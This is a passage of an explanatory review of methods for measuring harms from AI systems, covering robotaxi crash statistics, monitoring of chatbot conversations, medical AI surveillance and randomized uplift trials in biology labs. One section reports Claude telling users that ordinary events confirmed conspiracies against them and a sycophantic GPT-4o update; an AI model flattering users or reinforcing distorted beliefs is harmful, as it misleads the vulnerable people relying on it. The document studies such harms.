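Underreporting is a problem here too, but it makes human drivers look safer than they are. Americans don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has had to report even slight bumps. Teoh and colleagues adjusted for this by counting fewer robotaxi crashes. They read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes or possibly for 22% of the 736 crashes from all operators. Waymo instead raises the human figure. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the police figure by about 1.5. Without that correction, Waymo's rate of crashes causing any injury would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

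The human benchmark also depends on which streets it covers. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. For San Francisco, this gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues got 1.27 using the wider urban area and no correction for underreporting. Counting all its injury crashes, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, 55% below the lower overall benchmark of 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people wouldn't report, and the two figures cover different years.

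### Objections to the robotaxi comparison

Some critics object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. According to an insurance study, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. The effect of drunk driving is harder to remove because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis with either all drivers or careful ones. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis would want to compare them with its current drivers, while an engineer might ask how well a careful person could drive.

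Others point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Leaving out freeways and comparing the same areas removes much of this advantage, but neither analysis adjusts for time of day. The result also may not hold in new cities. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 3% higher than human drivers', though from only two crashes. Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. NHTSA can investigate crash reports that seem inconsistent, but its order doesn't cover mileage.

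Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people who could be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with no one inside. This can't explain the 68% difference in all crashes, but it does affect the injury figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reports that among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

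Deaths are too rare to compare over 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have averaged only about 1.1 and had none about a third of the time.

None of these rates applies to other operators. Jang includes those operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But a fleet with three times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this comparison can't show which operator is safer.

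Jang also found that the companies' wording can mislead an analyst. He used a language model to infer from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, partly because reading each report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

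### Sorting incidents into phases

For harms without a denominator like miles driven, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose that experts should judge which phase a type of incident has reached, much as health agencies declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic from incomplete case counts. They define six:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
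| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate, and countermeasures have had little effect |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less severe results |
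| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and minor |

Software first adjusts the incident counts for late reporting, growth in use and media attention. The experts then combine the adjusted counts with what they know about the technology. Each phase comes with suggested measures, from early monitoring to audits.

Abraham and colleagues tested the software on self-driving car data by comparing 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. The software assigned the same phase to both in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The news-based incident data therefore gave almost no indication of the trend in actual collisions.

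The researchers then tried to show that human judgment could do better. Using only the incident database and their knowledge of the industry, they picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is a weak test of the proposal because they didn't convene a panel and had already seen the official data. They also assumed that companies seldom let their cars become more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. But a phase is supposed to show whether the danger per mile is changing. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment rather than in risk.

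Their second case covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. The raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers classify deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated.

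The 2022 rise persisted under different analysis settings, and the paper concludes that the signal is sound enough to inform experts. This conclusion is too strong, because every variation used the same news-based incidents, and the driving case showed how badly such incidents can track the real trend. GitHub data also misses people who make deepfakes with commercial apps.

The label depended on judgment. Under the full six-phase rules, deepfakes fall in the "endemic, mitigated" phase, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because no countermeasure had been shown to reduce the risk broadly. Their reason is defensible, but a government deciding whether its current measures are working would draw different conclusions from the two labels.

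## Usage logs and comparisons without randomization

Usage logs include conversations that nobody complained about, and they provide the total needed to calculate how often a problem occurs, but someone still has to find the harmful conversations. Developers now use language models for this, but when a problem is rare, the conversations a model flags by mistake can outnumber the real cases. To find out what caused a change, an analyst also needs a comparison, and without randomization every comparison depends on assumptions that the analyst can't fully test with the data.

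### Harms that users like

People rarely complain about a conversation they enjoyed, even if it harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

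Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A complaint form would miss most of these conversations, as would the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI consulted before launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Labeling a million conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's tool of the same name works. A language model summarizes each conversation in a line or so, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose lists are close. The model then reads samples from each group, gives the group a title and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

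Clio is well suited to generating hypotheses because the analyst doesn't have to know what to look for. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But to protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so if an assistant recommends a fatal dose to one person, a report from their family will be more useful than Clio.

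Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough for a common topic such as web and mobile app development, which made up over 10% of a sample of one million real conversations. It is little help in measuring a topic that makes up 0.1%, because a few percent of misplaced conversations could outnumber those that belong there.

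Sharma and colleagues built on Clio to measure rare problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations such as purely technical requests, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of a similar kind for ChatGPT.

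| What the developer looked for | Share of conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | | |
| Claude: signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | | |
| Claude: a severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | | |
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT: possible suicidal planning or intent | | 0.15% | 0.05% |
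| ChatGPT: possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, since one counts conversations and the other counts users and messages. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. (For suicide, the message figure also includes vaguer signs than the user figure does.)

An overall rate also depends on what people use the assistant for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. If programmers moved to a separate product, the overall rate would rise without any conversation getting worse.

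Sharma and colleagues report that over 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania amounts to about 560,000 people. Like the early accounts of delusions, this figure can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, and someone with a long-standing illness can be counted every week.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations, or 0.1%, are dangerous. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, or 9,990. That makes 10,890 flagged conversations, of which 8% are dangerous. A company that used the share of conversations flagged as its estimate of the share that are dangerous would report 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

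| Specificity | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.10% |

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

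With 99% specificity, the corrected rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate can change this result a lot. If the analyst assumes 1% and the real false-alarm rate is 1.1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about double the true rate. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

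Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If they read 1,000 and find 83 dangerous ones, the analyst can estimate that between about 700 and 1,100 of all 10,890 are dangerous. This sample doesn't include the 100 dangerous conversations that the classifier missed, which make up about one in 9,900 of the 989,000 unflagged conversations. Having people read more conversations also reduces users' privacy.

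A second classifier can recheck the flagged conversations. If it has the same accuracy and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 810 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, so 89% of the final flags are right. Sharma and colleagues also used two models in sequence, but both came from Anthropic, and related models may well misclassify the same conversations.

In the validation, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate", so it would score over 95% on any test set with fewer than 5% severe cases. The figure also doesn't show how often a "severe" rating was right, which matters most for the estimate of 0.076%. That estimate represents about 1,140 conversations. If the two models together wrongly rated 0.038%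 of the harmless conversations as severe, half of the 1,140 would be false positives.

Other errors lower the estimates. The screening model kept only about 90% of the relevant conversations, and someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that their estimates of actual harm, such as the 0.048%, are probably too low. They could be right only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. The 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for misclassified or missed cases.

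OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't give the error rates of the classifiers behind its estimates. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's responses, not whether users were ill. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially.

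False alarms can also hide a trend. If the share of dangerous conversations doubled to 0.2%, the classifier with 99% specificity would flag 11,780 conversations instead of 10,890, only 8% more. A flu season that brought in more frightened but harmless messages, and pushed the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, would raise the original count by 9% even if the share of dangerous conversations stayed the same.

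### Four ways to look for causes

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a year of conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't claim that the new models caused the increase.

A before-and-after comparison can measure the effect of the release only if the outcome would have stayed the same without it. Here, the kind of user who rates conversations may have changed, or people may have come to trust Claude and confide in it more.

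A staggered rollout helps an analyst separate the effect of an update from changes that affect all users. Suppose the company in the invented case gives its new model to British users on 1 March and to Irish users on 1 April. From February to March, the share of unsafe answers rises from 0.20% to 0.35% in Britain. In Ireland, which still has the old model, it rises from 0.18% to 0.28%, perhaps because of the flu. The analyst subtracts the Irish rise of 0.10 points from the British rise of 0.15 and attributes the remaining 0.05 points to the update. This assumes that without the update, the share would have risen by the same amount in both countries. The assumption is more believable if the British and Irish shares rose and fell together throughout the previous year, but it would still be wrong if Britain had a worse flu outbreak than Ireland that March.

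If users choose their own version, an analyst can emulate a target trial by writing down the randomized trial that would answer the question and following its protocol as closely as the data allow. The protocol might include everyone who asked a health question in February, compare those who switched on 1 March with those who didn't, and count the unsafe answers each group received over the next 30 days. Without this protocol, an analyst might define "switchers" as people who used the new version all month, which would leave out anyone who got a dangerous answer on the second day and quit.

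The protocol doesn't make the groups alike, so the analyst must also adjust for differences in characteristics such as age and illness. The result is valid only if the analyst has measured everything that affects both the choice of version and the outcome, and if every kind of user includes some who switched and some who didn't. Researchers have checked some emulations against actual trials, but an analyst with a new question usually has no trial to check against.

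Researchers can test all three designs on an outcome the system couldn't have affected. If the update changed only medical answers, complaints about other subjects can serve this purpose, as in the invented case. The check works only if whatever distorts the main outcome would also distort the other one, so it can detect the effect of a new complaint button but can't rule out the effect of a news story about medical advice.

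### Endoscopists without their AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether endoscopists who get used to this help find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

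Four Polish centers introduced the AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, then used it on randomly chosen days as part of a trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

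The share of colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

Although the study took place inside a randomized trial, this result is a before-and-after comparison, with the usual weaknesses. The trial randomized which days had AI once the software had arrived, but not which patients came in the autumn and which in the winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients, and season as rival explanations.

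The later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The adjustment accounts for both differences, but it can't fully account for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

The endoscopists were also busier in the second period. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 at each center after the software arrived. The heavier workload might have led them to miss adenomas out of haste or fatigue. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

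Patients received sedation only if they asked for it, so the software shouldn't have affected how often it was used. But its use rose from 77.1% to 81.9%, more than chance would easily explain. The patients or the clinics had evidently changed in some way, though not necessarily in a way that makes adenomas harder to find.

The rollout was staggered by only 19 days, too little to separate the effect of the software from that of winter. If one center had waited six months, its detection rate would have shown whether endoscopists found fewer adenomas that winter even without the software.

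The study drew several letters. One, by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It suggests that endoscopists may shift their attention to other parts of the job, which need not be harmful. In a reply published alongside, three of the study's researchers say that they designed it to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials. They also suggest that existing trials, which found that AI increases detection by about 8 points, may exaggerate its benefit, because the endoscopists in the control groups may already have lost skill by using AI on other patients. A loss of 6 points would account for about three-quarters of that increase.

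*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
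|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The odds ratio for the experienced endoscopists was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues call their study a trial, but everyone went through the phases in the same order, so it is another before-and-after comparison. The inexperienced endoscopists reached the last phase about two years after they started, on average, and that much practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The researchers raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline either.

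The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning some endoscopists to receive AI and others to wait, then comparing the two groups on days without it.

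### When a prediction changes the outcome

Factors other than the AI system can change an outcome, but in medicine the system's own predictions often change it too. If software predicts that a patient will be sick after surgery, and a doctor therefore gives an anti-nausea drug that works, the prediction looks wrong. An assistant's warning can look wrong for the same reason if it persuades a user to go to hospital in time.

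In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) analyze this with a hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea with and without the drug. They start from a target trial and list where hospital records depart from it. For example, doctors may consult the algorithm only for difficult cases, and staff may be more likely to record nausea in patients the algorithm labeled high-risk.

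Treatment can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose the algorithm predicts that 800 patients will not get sick without the drug. Half of them have a 5% risk and half have a 30% risk. If nobody got the drug, 20 + 120 = 140 would get sick, so 82.5% of the predictions would be right. But doctors give the drug to 300 of the riskier patients. Of the 500 who go without it, only 20 + 30 = 50 get sick, so the algorithm seems to be right 90% of the time. A hospital that requires 85% accuracy would not notice that the algorithm falls short.

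Weighting can undo this. Only a quarter of the riskier patients went without the drug, so the analyst counts each of those untreated patients four times. The 30 sick patients then count as 120, which restores the figure of 82.5%. In real records, the analyst has to estimate that fraction, and the method fails if doctors relied on something the records don't contain, such as how anxious a patient looked. It also fails if doctors treat every riskier patient, which is more likely when the algorithm is more accurate, because there are then no untreated riskier patients to count.

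Randomization removes most of these difficulties. The hospital assigns the drug at random, perhaps with odds that favor the algorithm's advice, so the analyst knows each patient's exact probability of receiving it. Feng and colleagues think hospitals might agree to this for nausea, which isn't life-threatening. Hospitals could hardly do the same for sepsis, which can be fatal.

Feng and colleagues then simulated a sudden increase in risk among 40% of patients and compared how quickly different methods detected it. Ignoring the doctors' decisions worked badly, as expected. More surprisingly, randomized data led to faster detection only when the risk rose among patients who got the drug. When it rose among untreated patients, ordinary records led to faster detection, because the doctors in the simulation withheld the drug more often than random assignment did and so produced more data on those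 patients.

The most powerful methods checked whether the algorithm's risk estimates were too extreme for any group, a check that requires no weighting. With ordinary records, these methods still rely on the data capturing the doctors' reasons. Feng and colleagues consider ordinary records a reasonable choice if a hospital can accept a slow alarm in the worst case. These findings come from a small simulation of one invented algorithm, so they may not hold for others.

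### Monitoring as a formal test

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) worry about monitoring that has no statistical rules. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Checks are often manual and occasional, and patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in performance.

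They propose a sequence of hypothesis tests. One asks whether the patients or their outcomes have changed since release. If so, another asks whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a margin τ that the hospital set in advance. The null hypothesis is

performance at release − performance now ≤ τ

Suppose a model was right in 90% of 1,000 cases at release and is right in 86% of 1,000 cases now, and the hospital tolerates a drop of 2 points. A test with a 5% threshold doesn't raise an alarm at the observed 4-point drop, because a true drop of 2 points would produce one at least that large more than 5% of the time. The same percentages would raise an alarm with 2,000 cases in each sample. Labeling the extra cases may be expensive, since somebody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most informative cases to label,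 or using substitutes for the diagnosis such as billing codes, which can introduce errors.

Feng and colleagues also treat monitoring as hypothesis testing, with a limit on false alarms, so both groups agree that deployment data can test a claim as well as suggest one. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Dolin and colleagues guard mainly against chance and leave a full causal analysis to future work. In the nausea example, their test would compare the apparent 90% with the required 85% and pass the algorithm.

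Their framework doesn't yet cover language models either. A company applying it to the health assistant would first have to decide which answers were unsafe. If it used a classifier with 99% specificity, most of the answers flagged as unsafe in both samples would be safe.

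## Randomized trials of people using AI

A randomized trial of people using an AI system requires far fewer assumptions than a comparison of usage logs. Many of these trials measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. Randomized trials are slow and expensive, and the largest one yet run in a biology laboratory did not settle its main question.

### Novices in a laboratory

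By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of biology, but those results didn't show whether a beginner could use a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organization Active Site ran to find out.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

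The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began, and decided how to analyze the results before they learned who was in which group. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged the results didn't know who had it, because samples from the different groups arrived intermixed and labeled with codes.

| | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
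|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, but unlike the others, it could be biased by dropout. People were randomly assigned to use AI or not, and some then stopped coming to the laboratory. The groups lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12), so the bias is probably small.

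### What nine successes can show

The ratio in the first row is too imprecise to show whether AI helped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

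The result refutes some predictions. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of at most about 13%.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. These 21 results depend on one another because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a modest lead at the start of a task would reappear at later steps.

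The figure of 1.42 is best read as a plausible hypothesis from the trial. Testing it will require new participants.

Participants' own impressions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it helped them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

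### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for the research organization METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The cost is comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, two of which he puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

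A company that has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't wait for a trial like this. Righetti therefore proposes running one about twice a year, to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model. Suppose a January trial finds little uplift from models that score 60% on a benchmark, and a July trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points from models that score 80%. A company whose September model scores 82% then has reason to expect a gain of about that size. The two trials are much less help if the model scores 97%, and they can't help separate models once every new one gets nearly full marks.

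The proposal depends on developers being able to correct mistakes. If a trial shows that a model already on the market is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, as long as it still controls the model. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for wanting especially thorough reporting on open-weight models. Righetti adds that the proposal fails if the gap between trials is too long or the possible damage during it is intolerable.

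In those cases the trial has to come before the release. It would have to be larger than Active Site's, because a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubled risk gives little reassurance about an irreversible decision.

### When the AI changes and the control group cheats

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run studies of this kind. The studies had a median of 110 participants. Several of the problems the paper describes hardly arise in drug trials.

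A company can change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions during a trial without telling anyone. A cybersecurity practitioner noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests and concluded that the company had updated it. If such a change reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some of the group, its members are getting different treatments. In the Active Site trial, the AI group received two additional models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the final weeks. The group's results therefore reflect a mixture of models, and nobody can say how much any one of them helped.

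People in the control group can also use AI, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Drug trials have less of this problem because people given a placebo usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and 30% of the control group secretly use it and benefit just as much. The measured difference shrinks to 7 points, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

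Some practitioners suggest an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude them from the analysis. But excluding them could bias the comparison, because they may be the most determined people in the control group, and equally determined people in the AI group would stay in. It is safer to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and correct for the difference in AI use. If everyone in the AI group and 30% of the control group used AI, a measured difference of 7 points becomes a corrected effect of 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 points. Active Site blocked AI tools on its network and on the devices it supplied, and only 4 of the 76 controls reported using any, which is too few to matter.

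As people come to rely on AI, some refuse to work without it. *Cyborg evals* quotes a February 2026 update from METR, which said that 30% to 50% of the software developers it surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, a trial of the remaining ones will underestimate how useful it is.

Participants may also learn slowly. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift today and much more after six months of practice. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot what was going wrong. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, but that comparison wasn't randomized, so the result may partly reflect struggling participants asking more questions.

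A trial can therefore measure how well people use AI now, when the company needs to know how well they will use it in two years. Active Site trained everyone beforehand, which narrows this gap, but four hours of training probably doesn't narrow it by much.

Finally, the outcome a trial measures may not capture the harm. Researchers who study misuse can test only a few of the ways someone might do damage, so finding no uplift in one doesn't rule it out in the others. They may also have to measure plans instead of actions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and a consultancy in which non-experts wrote plans for attacks and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the unreleased model. The study confirmed a material gain in only one of four weapon categories. The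 Active Site result suggests that a gain in the quality of a written plan may not carry over to laboratory work.

Amazon's trial also included a comparison that wasn't randomized. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from having a second day.

### Proposed standards

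*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for avoiding such problems, based on four established kinds of validity and a fifth principle about openness:

| Principle | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The outcome measures what people care about | Essays get longer, and the researchers call them better |
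| Internal validity | The AI caused the difference | Half the control group used a chatbot |
| External validity | The result applies to the people and settings in the claim | Students stand in for experienced professionals |
| Statistical conclusion validity | The numbers support the claim | Too few people succeed to show a difference |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Others can check the work and repeat it | Nobody recorded which version of the model people used |

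Under the guidelines' template for stating results, the Active Site trial's result would read roughly as follows: among novices in the Boston area, over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 language models changed the rate of completing three laboratory tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −9 to 6), compared with internet access alone. Any wider claim needs more evidence. This wording is much harder to misread than "AI does not help novices".

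For novel claims about cause and effect, the guidelines also lower the usual significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the search through 200 categories of complaint, with the same 80% power, the stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms from 9.5 to about 1 and raise the share of alarms that are real from 46% to 89%. But to keep that power, a trial like Active Site's would need about 600 people in each group instead of 320. At its actual size, its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would fall from 36% to less than 10%.

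This tradeoff is reasonable for a claim that an AI tutor improves grades, but not for a trial meant to detect a danger, where missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. A company deciding whether to add a safeguard should weigh the harms of those two errors, as in the earlier decision rule, and might well act on a result that falls far short of the 0.5% threshold. The guidelines allow for this because, under them, researchers report effect sizes and intervals and call evidence "suggestive" or "strong" instead of sorting it into significant and not significant. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes research better.

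### Description instead of statistical power

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory think formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. They randomly chose five to use ChatGPT, running the o1 model, as well as the internet. Everyone had two attempts at a common three-day procedure.

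| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more people could have been statistically significant at the 5% level. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

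Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a test to be very informative. They would rather record in detail what people do with the AI and where they go wrong. Their own observations support this approach, because they revealed things that a success rate would not have. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. From this the researchers learned that instructions for particular machines were a weak point, and that a developer might hinder misuse by having its model refuse to give them.

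They also recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that a person who fails at one can still attempt the next. This would have helped the Active Site trial, where participants could attempt one of the core tasks only after succeeding at another. The result on the later task therefore partly reflects who reached it.

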